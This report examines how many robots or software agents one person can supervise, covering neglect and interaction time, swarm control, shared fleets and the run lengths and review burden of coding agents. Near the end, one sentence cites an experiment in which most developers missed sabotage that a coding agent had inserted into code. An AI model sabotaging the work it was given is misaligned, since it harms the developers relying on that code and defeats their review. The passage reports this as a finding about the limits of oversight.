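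Most real jobs fall between the first two cases, because the operator has to split the robots into groups and give each group a different task. If the groups don't interfere with one another, the fan-out equation applies to groups instead of robots. Suppose a group needs 20 seconds of instruction and can then work alone for 60 seconds. One operator can supervise four such groups, which means 4 robots with one robot per group, or 40 with ten per group. If the groups do interfere with one another, the operator's effort grows faster than the number of groups. *OrchVis* (2025) applies the same reasoning to software agents to argue for putting a lead agent between the person and the other agents.

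### Measuring coordination demand

Michael Lewis's group at Pittsburgh extended the neglect model to robots that depend on one another. In the original model, the operator is free for the whole of a robot's neglect time (NT). But if two robots are pushing a box, an operator who has just instructed one may have to turn at once to the other, or the box will swing round. The time spent controlling other robots to keep them in step with the first is its occupied time (OT). Coordination demand (CD) is the share of the neglect time that this takes up:

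CD = OT / NT

Coordination demand is 0 for an independent robot and 1 if the operator has no free time. Suppose the operator instructs robot A for 20 seconds, and A can then push for 60. During those 60 seconds, the operator spends 30 adjusting robot B so that the two stay level. A's coordination demand is 30/60, or 0.5. The pair takes up 50 seconds in every 80, so the operator can't supervise a second pair. The same person could have managed four independent robots with the same neglect and interaction times.

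Lewis's group tested the measure by having 14 people push a box along a corridor with two simulated robots. In one session, participants steered the robots directly. In the other two, they could also place waypoints, markers that a robot drives to by itself. They had a matching task to do whenever they were free.

Nobody did any of the matching task while steering, so coordination demand was 1, as expected. With waypoints, people had some free time, but less when one of the robots was a weaker model with three wheels. The unequal robots pushed unevenly, so the operator had to correct them more often. A designer who calculated fan-out from each robot's own times would miss this extra work, because it comes from how the robots are paired.

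Results from a search task were less clear-cut. Nineteen people each had three "explorer" robots, which could map a building but had no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but couldn't map. To record a victim's position, the operator had to use an inspector to find the victim in an area an explorer had already mapped. The explorers' scanners had a range of 20 metres in one version of the task and 5 metres in another. In a third version, also with 5-metre scanners, each explorer followed an inspector automatically.

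Automatic following, in which software took over the coordination, sharply reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent on control. It also seemed to raise the number of victims found, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

But low coordination demand did not always go with good results. People found more victims with the 20-metre scanners than with the 5-metre ones, even though the explorers' coordination demand was higher with the 20-metre scanners. An explorer that maps a large area gives the inspectors more places to search, so the operator has more useful commands to give. One participant's demand was only 0.19 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors because the participant was ignoring some of the robots. The measure is good for finding out where an operator's time goes, but a designer who only tried to minimise it could end up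 with robots that don't work together.

In an earlier experiment by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, 14 people each ran two 20-minute searches with three simulated robots. In one search, the robots divided the unexplored areas among themselves. In the other, they stopped after each command. People found more victims and covered more ground when the robots cooperated. They also switched between robots more often, and people who switched more found more victims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the improvement to coordination alone, because the cooperating robots also planned their own routes, which the robots in the other search couldn't do.

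### Calling a play

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applies an idea from team sports to robots. A captain can start a complicated movement with a word because the team has practised it in advance. Similarly, the operator calls a named plan and adds any constraints that matter, and the software works out the rest.

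Miller and Parasuraman developed the idea further in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). They argue that the operator and the machines need a shared model of the task, which breaks each job into smaller jobs and those into steps. The operator can then delegate at whatever level suits the moment. "Watch this building" leaves almost everything to the software, while "watch this building with these three drones, from the north" leaves much less. Calling a play takes very little time, though each added constraint adds to it. Reviewing the software's plan before it starts takes longer still, but gives the operator a better idea of what the robots will do.

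Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe a system that works this way. One of its plays, "Surveil", gathers information about a building:

1. The operator, called the swarm commander, wears a virtual-reality headset that shows a model of the town. The commander points a hand controller at a building and picks Surveil from a menu.
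2. The commander can name particular vehicles, choose a labelled group, or let the software choose.
3. If the choice is left open, the software looks for nearby vehicles with the right equipment. For the outside of a building, it needs a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera.
4. Each drone plans its own route. It climbs above the roofs and trees, flies to the building and descends to look for coded tags, which stand for such things as enemies, bombs and clues.
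5. If a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its part in the play.
6. Drones that have finished fly back to the launch area by themselves. If the play fails, a synthetic voice announces it.

In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. The commander can still take a more direct role, but workload tends to rise when they pick vehicles one by one.

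Evidence that plays help comes mainly from simulations. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) report in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* that a delegation interface improved performance in RoboFlag, a capture-the-flag game for teams of robots. The number of robots one person can manage with plays seems to depend on how closely the robots must work together. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011) report in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* that people have managed 50 to 200 simulated robots with simple plays such as grouping and searching. Researchers have tried more complicated plays, such as a coordinated rendezvous, only with smaller teams.

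### When no play fits

A play may suit most of the robots but not all. For example, one robot might be stuck behind a fence, and another might have found something the play doesn't cover. The operator then has to go back to commanding those robots one at a time, and the effort grows with the number of exceptions.

A new calculation shows how much the limit on team size depends on the share of robots that need individual help. Suppose a play takes 20 seconds to call and keeps a team busy for another 60. During those 60 seconds, the operator can help three robots for 20 seconds each. If one robot in a hundred needs help in each round, the operator can manage a team of 300. If one in ten needs it, the limit is 30. If every robot needs it, the limit is three, one fewer than without the play, because calling the play takes time. These figures ignore the time robots spend waiting for help, which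 would lower all the limits.

Once an operator can command a whole team at once, making exceptions rarer increases the size of the team they can supervise far more than making the command faster. If rounds stayed the same length, cutting the time to call the play from 20 seconds to 10 would allow only half an intervention more per round. Halving the rate of exceptions would double the size of the team.

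A system can also make exceptions easier to handle. In the system Adams and colleagues describe, the commander doesn't have to steer a blocked vehicle. The vehicle first tries to find its own way out. If it fails, the commander can order a "Nudge", which moves it a set distance (upward, for a drone) before it plans a new route. The commander can also stop the vehicle and give it a new goal, or send it back to the launch area.

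### A hundred vehicles in a training town

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested this system in six field exercises in mock towns where the US Army practises urban operations. At the last one, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the two people who took turns as commander. The team fielded up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles during the exercise, all small and costing about $750 to $3,900 each. It could also add up to 100 simulated vehicles, which looked much the same to the commander.

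The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the vehicles. The team had done much of the planning beforehand by preparing a mission plan made up of many plays, and the commander started each phase when the time seemed right. Typically, the vehicles first gathered information all over the town, then searched for a particular target and secured it.

Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

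Some periods were more difficult than the average suggests. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team wanted as many vehicles as possible in the air and on the streets. The commander launched a plan of eight plays for 91 physical vehicles, and many of them immediately blocked one another. The commander would usually have waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves, but this time stepped in early to keep them moving. Then the mock enemies in the town disabled large numbers of vehicles, and the commander had to work out which returning vehicles had finished and which had been "hit".

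In those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure dropped to just under 5%, but the longest unbroken overload came in this later period. It lasted about three and a half minutes, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. Both episodes suggest that the hard part was keeping track of the vehicles' condition, which sending one command to a group doesn't make easier.

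Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. The trials show that one person can direct a very large group in difficult outdoor conditions, including cold and strong wind. On the main days of data collection, between 81 and 93 of the vehicles were physical, and simulated ones took the total past 100. After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but not all at once. These totals aren't fan-outs, because fan-out counts only the robots working at the same time, and the number of active vehicles fell steeply whenever the mock enemies disabled them. Nobody repeated the missions with 30 or 60 vehicles, so we don't know whether a smaller group would have done as well.

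The commander also had help from other team members, who watched for accidents, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to "revive" disabled drones. A commercial fleet would need such people too, and a ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles does not count them.

The workload figures also have weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so a newcomer would probably have found the job harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload, which would have hidden any moment when a commander had far too much to look at. The noise meter kept failing too. However, stress seems to have pushed some estimates too high, since it raises heart rate and breathing even in someone who is hardly moving. The commanders' own ratings were lower, averaging 33 on a 100-point scale, compared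 with 47 for the estimates.

### Steering a swarm

OFFSET's vehicles received tasks and planned their own routes. Kolling and colleagues use the word "swarm" more narrowly, for robots that follow simple rules about their neighbours and surroundings. Fish schools and bird flocks inspired many of the rules. The group's behaviour emerges from these rules. No single robot has a plan for the whole group that the operator could edit, so the operator has to influence the group in other ways.

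The simplest way to command a group is to select some or all of the robots and switch them to a different behaviour, for instance from spreading out to gathering. The operator needs a library of behaviours and some understanding of what each will look like.

Another way to control a group is to change the numbers in the rules its members follow. In one well-known model of animal groups, each individual moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those a little further off, and moves towards those beyond them. Changing the sizes of these three zones can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring or a flock that travels in one direction. Designers often set these numbers in advance, but the survey found hardly any studies in which operators changed them during a mission.

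Operators can also direct robots by placing virtual beacons in their surroundings. A beacon makes any robot near it behave in a certain way until the operator removes it. Virtual pheromones work similarly but fade with time, like an ant trail. In a simulation, operators used them to direct up to 50,000 robots. The operator's effort depends on the size of the area, not on the number of robots in it.

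Finally, the operator can steer one robot or a few and rely on the others to react. Goodrich and colleagues compared leaders, which the others follow, with "predators", which the others flee. People influenced the group more effectively through leaders than through predators. But when robots dropped their normal behaviour to follow a leader, the group lost its original structure. When they kept that behaviour and the leader only added a pull, one leader was not enough, and the group could break apart. For some kinds of group, it worked better to have several robots respond to both the operator and their neighbours.

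Andreas Kolling and colleagues compared selection with beacons in *Human Swarm Interaction* (2013), an experiment in which 32 people directed simulated foraging robots. Selection generally worked better and held up better as the swarm grew. This is a little surprising, because selection requires the operator to deal with particular robots, while a beacon acts on whichever robots come near. However, the participants had no training with swarms, and the survey suggests that beacons may need more practice.

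The same experiment compared people with simple automatic rules. The automatic swarms did better in open areas, but people adapted better among obstacles. In both settings, the swarms that people controlled fell short of the best results the researchers thought possible. An operator who can direct a large swarm may therefore not be improving its work, so a test of any group interface should include a run without an operator.

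### When attention does harm

The fan-out model assumes that a robot's performance declines after the operator stops attending to it. A swarm's performance may instead improve for a while, because robots that have just received a new direction need time to turn, spread the change to their neighbours and close up again. If another command arrives before they have finished, the swarm may split, with some robots following the old direction and others the new one.

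Kolling and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while between commands. In a target search, operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm settle first. There is therefore a minimum time to leave a swarm alone, as well as a maximum. If a swarm takes 40 seconds to settle and starts to drift off course after 100, the best time for the next command is between those two points. An operator with several swarms can spend the first 40 seconds on the others without harming this one's performance. An operator with only one swarm and nothing else to do may be tempted to keep adjusting it.

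In another study, operators had to choose when to send a swarm from one formation to the next, and over the session they learned to wait until close to the best moment. A display that predicted the swarm's movement helped, since the right time is hard to judge by eye.

### Larger teams, less control over each robot

Group commands save effort because the operator doesn't have to command each robot separately. Perkins, in the dissertation that separated a robot's ability from the operator's use of attention, extends the model to robots that take commands as a group. The extended model predicted fan-out accurately for robots commanded singly or as a group, whereas the older formulas failed with groups. Perkins concludes that very large teams need group commands, but that these have measurable drawbacks. As the team grows, the operator becomes less able to see what each robot is doing ("observability")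 and to change what it does ("directability").

An example separate from Perkins's equations shows how observability is lost. Suppose one operator supervises four groups, and the display shows only what share of each group is working. An alert appears when that share drops below 80%.

| Robots per group | Robots in total | Stopped robots that cause no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |
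| 10 | 40 | up to 8 |
| 20 | 80 | up to 16 |

If one robot stops in a group of four, the share still working falls to 75% and the operator gets an alert at once, but two robots can stop in a group of ten without triggering one. With four groups of ten, eight robots may be idle without the operator knowing. That still leaves 32 working robots, far more than the 16 possible with groups of four, so the larger groups are clearly better for a job like mapping a field. They would be a poor choice if each stopped robot might be blocking an exit. A stricter alert would reveal the idle robots, but the operator would then have to spend time on them individually.

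Experiments with swarms suggest that summary displays are often good enough. Kolling and colleagues describe a foraging task in which some operators saw every robot's position and others saw only the swarm's centre and average direction. The two groups performed about equally well in this task, where no single robot mattered much. A display that showed the position of only one robot at a time did not give operators a picture of the whole swarm.

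The loss of directability is clearest when one member of a group has to do something different. The operator must find that robot, take it out of the group, instruct it and later put it back. If finding, removing and returning the robot takes 15 seconds and instructing it takes 20, each exception takes 35 seconds instead of 20. An operator with 60 seconds to spare could then fully help only one robot per round instead of three. *A review of human swarm interaction* lists the control of "swarms of swarms" among the problems that still need research, along with poor communications and trust.

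Commands in ordinary language could make some of those steps quicker. The 2015 survey describes robots that a person could select by looking at them, then add to a group or set to work by voice, provided the robots were in sight. A single sentence such as "the two drones nearest the bridge, come back" selects robots, splits them from their group and instructs them, where a menu might need a separate step for each action.

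But speech only shortens the time it takes to express a command. The operator still has to notice a problem and decide what to do about it, and the OFFSET commanders seemed to struggle with this. Ordinary sentences also leave out details. "Search the north side" doesn't specify how many robots should go, or whether they should abandon their present work. The software has to fill in these details, as it does with a play, but a play has a fixed meaning that the operator can learn in advance. If the software misunderstands a sentence, the whole group may set off in the wrong direction, so it would often be worth showing the operator the plan first. Five seconds of checking would add a quarter to a 20-second command for one robot, but divided among a group of 40 it would add only an eighth of a second per robot.

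## Do several operators sharing one fleet do better than one each?

Operators who share a fleet should keep slightly more robots working than operators who divide it between them, because a robot can get help from whoever is free. Experiments haven't clearly shown this gain. In simulated search and rescue, pairs who shared 24 robots found about as many victims as pairs who took 12 each, although the pairs who shared found the work less demanding.

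### The case for one queue

When each operator is responsible for a separate part of the fleet, only that operator helps the robots in it. Air traffic control works this way, with a controller for each sector. In a shared fleet, any free operator takes the next robot that stops, as in a call centre.

The figures below are new calculations, not published results. They extend the earlier one-operator queue to several operators and use the same robots, which run for 60 seconds and then need 20 seconds of help on average.

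| Arrangement | Robots running per operator | Wait per cycle (s) | Operators busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator owns 4 robots | 2.4 | 21 | 79% |
| 2 operators share 8 | 2.5 | 14 | 85% |
| 4 operators share 16 | 2.7 | 10 | 89% |

When two operators supervise four robots each, they keep about 4.8 of the eight running. If they share all eight, they keep about 5.1 running, a gain of 7%. With separate fleets, about 21% of the time one operator has nothing to do while the other has a robot waiting. With a shared fleet, the free operator can attend to that robot, so the operators are also busier.

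*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) cites a proof that one shared queue gives shorter average waits than separate queues when requests arrive at random and everyone works at the same speed. It also cites research showing that combining queues sometimes does harm. This can happen when jobs differ greatly in length. If both operators are busy with ten-minute problems, a robot that needs five seconds of help has to wait for one of them to finish. An operator reserved for quick requests could have helped it at once.

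### What the calculation leaves out

An operator who shares a fleet will often get a robot that a colleague helped last time, and has to find out what it was doing. If this raises the average interaction time from 20 seconds to about 22.3, it cancels the gain from sharing eight robots. In Crandall and colleagues' maze experiment, people took 1.6 seconds longer per interaction when software chose the robot. An increase of that size would remove about 70% of the gain.

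When two operators share a fleet, about half of their visits are to a robot that the same person helped last time, so the other half could each take about 4.6 seconds longer before sharing did worse than having one fleet each. With four operators, the same person returns on only about a quarter of visits, so lost context is more of a problem in larger pools.

Two people may also try to help the same robot. In Whetten and colleagues' simulator, a robot obeyed whichever command came last, even if the two operators were sending it in opposite directions. Or both operators may leave a robot alone because each assumes the other is dealing with it. Miyauchi, Lopes and Groß (2023) warn of this "diffusion of responsibility" in *Sharing the Control of Robot Swarms Among Multiple Human Operators*. The calculation assumes that someone notices every stopped robot immediately.

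It also leaves out a possible benefit. Two people watching the same cameras may spot things that one would miss.

### A second operator for the same job

Whetten and colleagues tested what a second person adds. Sixteen people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, all of them married couples or friends. Some had six robots for finding bombs in buildings, and the rest also had eight robots for clearing mines outdoors. Pairs shared all the robots and could talk only through a chat window. These are the averages after 20 minutes:

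| | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found (6 robots, 12 bombs) | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found (14 robots, 65 mines) | 28.0 | 30.5 |

Twice as many people found about 42% more bombs but only 9% more mines. Whetten and colleagues attribute the bomb result to task saturation, since there were only five buildings to search. They call the mine result "task diffusion". Most mines lay near the entrances, where they blocked the bomb robots. Once people had cleared these, the remaining mines were scattered, harder to find and less important, so adding people helped little.

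The second person did make the job easier. With 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and rated the mental activity 36% lower. About 69% of the people in pairs thought they had done at least satisfactorily. Each of them had over a third fewer active robots than someone working alone, so they seem to have had attention to spare.

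Nobody told the pairs how to divide the work, but in many of them one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. The better mine-finder in each pair found 26 mines on average, and the other found four. Pairs found more mines when the partners differed more in how many mine robots they kept active, with a correlation of 0.89. For bombs, the correlation was close to zero.

Whetten and colleagues conclude that specialisation is a key element of good performance with mixed fleets. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if one partner hardly uses the mine robots, the gap between them is about the number the other keeps active, and a pair with more active mine robots will find more mines however they divide the work. Also, only about eight pairs had mine robots.

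### Spare time as an advantage

Whetten and colleagues then simulated what operators could do with spare attention. In the simulation, operators handling as many robots as they can return to each one just as its performance reaches its lowest level. Operators with fewer robots can return earlier and raise performance further, up to a maximum.

Each robot needed a tenth of the operator's time, so fan-out was 10. But the team did best when the operator supervised only five robots, half of that capacity. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication.

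The model's settings strongly favour this result. A robot that gets attention only when it is due never exceeds a tenth of its best possible performance, while one that gets extra visits can reach the maximum. Real robots that already work well between visits have much less to gain from extra ones. Whetten and colleagues say that the best amount of spare capacity depends on the model's assumptions. The model also compares one operator with two who each have a separate fleet, so the result supports giving each operator fewer robots but does not show whether operators should share them.

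### Twenty-four robots, owned or shared

In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2009) had pairs of operators set routes for 24 simulated rescue robots. Pairs who took 12 robots each did marginally better than pairs who shared all 24, searching a larger area but finding no more victims.

A larger study of 60 pairs added robots that planned their own routes. It had 15 pairs for each combination of owned or shared robots and manual or automatic routes. The 30 pairs who shared robots are the ones described earlier, among whom those with automatic routes found 29% more victims than those with manual routes. *Teams for Teams* (2010) calls the effects of team organisation "equivocal". According to Gao and colleagues, the journal article on the study, *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), found no significant difference in performance between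 pairs who shared robots and pairs who didn't, but slightly lower workload among those who shared.

Wang and colleagues had expected sharing to help most with freeing stuck robots, because any available operator could step in. But the self-directed robots covered just as much ground without any help, so few of them had to wait for an operator. The operators spent most of their effort watching cameras, and sharing caused confusion in that task. Pairs who shared robots deleted nearly half of the marks they had placed for victims, compared with about 16% for pairs in which each operator had their own robots.

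The 30 pairs that shared robots could also choose how to organise themselves: 11 controlled all the robots jointly, 12 divided them up, and seven did some of each. The joint pairs found more victims and marked them more accurately, and *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (2010) concludes that the results favoured shared authority. However, much of the difference may come from automation, because eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, while nine of the 12 split pairs had to set routes by hand. An analysis that accounted for automation still found an effect of organisation on victims found per square metre, but the pairs chose their own approach, and more capable pairs may have preferred joint control.

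### A lighter load for the busier partner

Later, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012), Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli used the same simulator with robots that planned their own routes. They gave 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers, three 25-minute sessions each. Half of the pairs shared control of 24 robots, and in the other half each person controlled 12.

| Average per session | 12 robots each | 24 shared |
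|---|---|---|
| Time each pair spent talking (s) | 53 | 178 |
| Time each person spent steering robots by hand (s) | 1,167 | 1,055 |
| Marks each pair deleted | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or misplaced marks. The number of victims was fixed, which may have hidden part of any advantage, since a faster pair would run out of easy-to-find victims sooner.

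People who shared a fleet rated their workload lower, especially for effort and frustration. The more heavily loaded partner in each pair benefited most, while the other reported about the same workload either way. Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims each found, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the stronger partner covering for the weaker one.

Talking took time but may have prevented mistakes. Among pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors. Some pairs agreed in advance who would handle which robots, dividing them by number or location, and changed the plan when necessary. Others announced each robot as they took it.

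Gao and colleagues (2014) built a simulation from these data to test when such backup matters. They made one operator up to six times slower. With separate robots, the slow operator was busy for about three times as long as the partner, compared with about one and a half times as long with shared robots. The number of missed victims also rose more slowly with shared robots. Sharing also worked better when most victims appeared in front of one half of the robots. When the work arrived evenly, separate fleets kept the workload at least as balanced, and they had an advantage if one partner was inclined to slack off, because in a shared fleet the other partner silently picks up the work.

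### Dividing the roles

Operators can also divide a fleet by type of work. In 2009, Lewis, Wang and colleagues proposed three roles: a commander gives single orders to the whole fleet, operators deal with individual robots, and coordinators handle robots that depend on one another. The person who launches a search of a whole district then doesn't have to stop to free a robot stuck in a doorway. They based the proposal on an analysis of how effort grows with team size. Their experiments did not test the roles and compared only owned robots with shared ones.

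Operators can also have their own robots and lend them to each other. Miyauchi and colleagues tested this with 26 pairs, who led 20 simulated robots to tasks that each needed between one and 12 robots. In some trials, operators could send robots to their partner. In the others, both had to bring their groups to any task too large for one group. Lending did not reliably raise scores, but it reduced the robots' total travel, and participants considered it useful. It also kept responsibility clear, because every robot in a group had one leader at a time.

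How operators communicate matters in all these arrangements. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), a study with 28 operators, found that combining communication modes worked better than using any single one. Operators' preferences and attitudes also affected how they worked together, so two people who are each good operators may not work well as a pair.

### When sharing pays

Sharing helps most when requests are short and standard. To tell whether a lane is closed, for example, an operator may need only the picture on the screen, so any operator can answer as quickly as the one who handled the previous request. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) modelled remote-driving centres for autonomous vehicles, where many requests can arrive at once, and found that pooling operators in this way substantially reduces the number needed. It left differences in request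 type and operator skill to later work.

Uneven demand is another reason to share. Suppose one operator's four robots run for an average of 40 seconds between stops and the other's run for 120, and each stop still takes 20 seconds to deal with. In a new calculation with the same queueing model, if the operators keep separate fleets, the first is busy 90% of the time and the second 53%. If they share, both are busy about 82% of the time, and the average number of robots running rises from 5.0 to 5.4. Output rises by less than 8%, but sharing relieves the overloaded operator, much as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

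Giving each operator their own robots works better for problems with a history. In the example fleet of eight, sharing loses its advantage once catching up on a robot's situation adds more than about 11% to the average interaction. If help takes ten minutes and robots run for half an hour, the limit is about 70 seconds. An operator can learn a robot's position and last command in that time, but probably not why a colleague has already rejected two routes, or what the customer asked for that morning. A shared log would shorten the catching up, though writing it also takes time.

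Many fleets have both kinds of request. Operators could share the queue by default, but whoever takes on a long problem would stay with that robot until it is solved while colleagues cover the rest. None of these experiments tested that rule. A fair test would need robots that often ask for help, since the rescue robots asked too rarely to show the effect of a shared queue.

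## How can neglect time and interaction time be estimated for software agents?

A company can estimate a software agent's neglect time from the agent's logs, but it has to measure interaction time separately, because logs rarely record how long people spend reviewing the work. Usage data from 2025 and 2026 show that about half of coding agents' runs last a minute or less, while a few last most of an hour. Review may limit fan-out more than run length does. If review time grows in proportion to running time, fan-out has an upper limit no matter how long agents can run.

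### From robots to coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests until it has done what the person asked or needs help. A "run" here means everything the agent does from when it receives an instruction until it next stops.

| Quantity | Robot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | Until performance falls below the threshold | Until the agent finishes, asks a question, stalls or makes an unacceptable error |
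| Interaction time | Choosing the robot, recovering context, planning, giving the command | Writing the task, answering questions, reviewing the result, correcting it |
| Wait time | The robot stands idle until the operator starts to help | A question or a finished result sits unread |
| Threshold | Such as half of full speed | Such as passing the tests and needing no major changes |

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. Developers usually stepped in when an agent finished, asked for clarification, hit an error or took unexpectedly long. They missed questions and errors most often.

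A software agent may give no sign that it has made a mistake. Suppose an agent misreads its task after three minutes, keeps working and reports success after 20. Its neglect time was only three minutes, because the person will have to throw away everything it did after the mistake. An operator can see on a map that a robot is heading into a dead end, but a developer may have to read the code to find the agent's mistake.

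Idleness matters less for software agents than for most robots, because a stopped agent doesn't burn fuel or block a doorway. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of records from three deployed agents and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. One small drawback is that providers store processed text only temporarily, so the model may have to process it again after a pause. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, found that the share of text reused from storage averaged 90% within a run but fell to 55% when the person sent the next instruction. The larger drawback is delay, which matters only if someone needs the result soon. Idleness matters more for an agent that watches a live system for faults, since it does its job only while it is running.

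### Agents write faster than people read

Watching an agent closely enough to catch its mistakes is rarely practical. Models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed eight months of work by 43 developers and found that OpenAI's agent Codex had a median speed of 34 tokens per second and Anthropic's Claude Code 47. Long and colleagues compare these speeds with an average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, or about 5.3 tokens per second. The agents therefore write six to nine times as fast as a person reads.

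That comparison leaves out the time agents spend waiting for tests and other tools. Zhu and colleagues recorded 187 million tokens of output over 2,783 hours of running time, or about 19 tokens per second overall. This is still three and a half times reading speed, though some of the output is reasoning that the developer can't see.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code averaged about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output per instruction. Reading that output would take ten minutes. For people with expert knowledge of the task, the average was 3,200 words, or more than 13 minutes of reading.

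Developers can skip most of this text and review only the final changes, but that also takes time. A blog post that Long and colleagues cite estimates that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code per minute, while agents write 140 to 200. At that reading speed, a person can review 100 to 200 lines in five minutes.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives run lengths for Anthropic's customers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The table compares both datasets with one week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026 and with the TraceLab developers.

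| Source | Agent | Median | 90th percentile | Mean | Longest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 45 s | – | – | 1 in 1,000 exceeded 45 min in early January 2026 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code | 20 s | Under 90 s | – | 1 in 1,000 exceeded 55 min |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 63 s | 6.5 min | 6.6 min | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | 38 s | 6.4 min | 4.3 min | 1 in 100 exceeded 44 min |

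A few long runs account for much of the total time. In the Copilot data, 90% of the runs are shorter than the mean. If every interaction took two minutes, fan-out would be 1.5 using the median run length and 4.3 using the mean. The formula should use the mean because it depends on total running time and total interaction time. But someone who opened four sessions based on the mean estimate would often find several short runs ending together.

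These run lengths also depend on how long people chose to let the agent work, so they are closer to activity time than to neglect time. A developer who asks for one small change at a time gets short runs from any agent, just as people in Olsen and Wood's mazes gave capable robots short goals. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code run lengths rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the models could already work alone for longer than people let them.

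Run lengths can also include time spent waiting for a person. In the TraceLab data, Claude Code asks some questions through a tool, so the minutes it waits for an answer count as tool time. Waits for permission to run a command may also be counted. An analyst has to subtract both kinds of wait before using run lengths as neglect times.

### Interruptions and corrections

Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of runs, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also let it act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

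Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code runs but objected to the result after about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. A language model classified these responses, and some of the objections may have been minor. Even so, an agent that has visibly stopped has not necessarily done acceptable work.

The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of runs, less often than people interrupted. The studies had different users and may have counted questions differently, so a company should measure how often agents ask for help in its own work.

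People miss some errors entirely. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code that people had committed to their projects' history. The scanner found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents had written almost all of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written it all. The kinds of project may have differed too, but the result shows that code can contain errors even when nobody complains about it. In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

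### Why METR's time horizon is not a neglect time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called time horizon, which people might mistake for neglect time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human would need, not how long the model takes.

An agent's running time differs from its time horizon, which is measured by how long tasks take humans. Anthropic explains the difference using Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Only about one Claude Code run in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes, but an agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, so short runs don't mean that people used a small fraction of the model's ability. Baumann and colleagues describe their 55-minute runs as "well below" a later METR estimate of 12 hours, but the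 55 minutes are the agent's running time and the 12 hours are a human's working time.

A faster model can shorten an agent's neglect time without changing its time horizon, because the tasks are no harder for a human. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a run consisted only of generating text, this mode would shorten it from ten minutes to four, and the agent would need its next instruction sooner. Olsen and Wood saw the same effect when they sped up their robots and fan-out fell.

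The estimate also depends on the success rate required, because few people would leave an agent alone on a task it has only an even chance of completing. Suppose an agent has a five-hour horizon at 50%, works ten times as fast as a person, and is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of the task. It would succeed at least 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 46 minutes or less, and it would finish those in less than five minutes. This conversion is only an illustration, because real agents' errors may not be spread so evenly.

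METR's tests also involve no human interaction or real-world consequences, so a time horizon doesn't measure how long a person would need to explain the task or check the result.

### Measuring both times from real sessions

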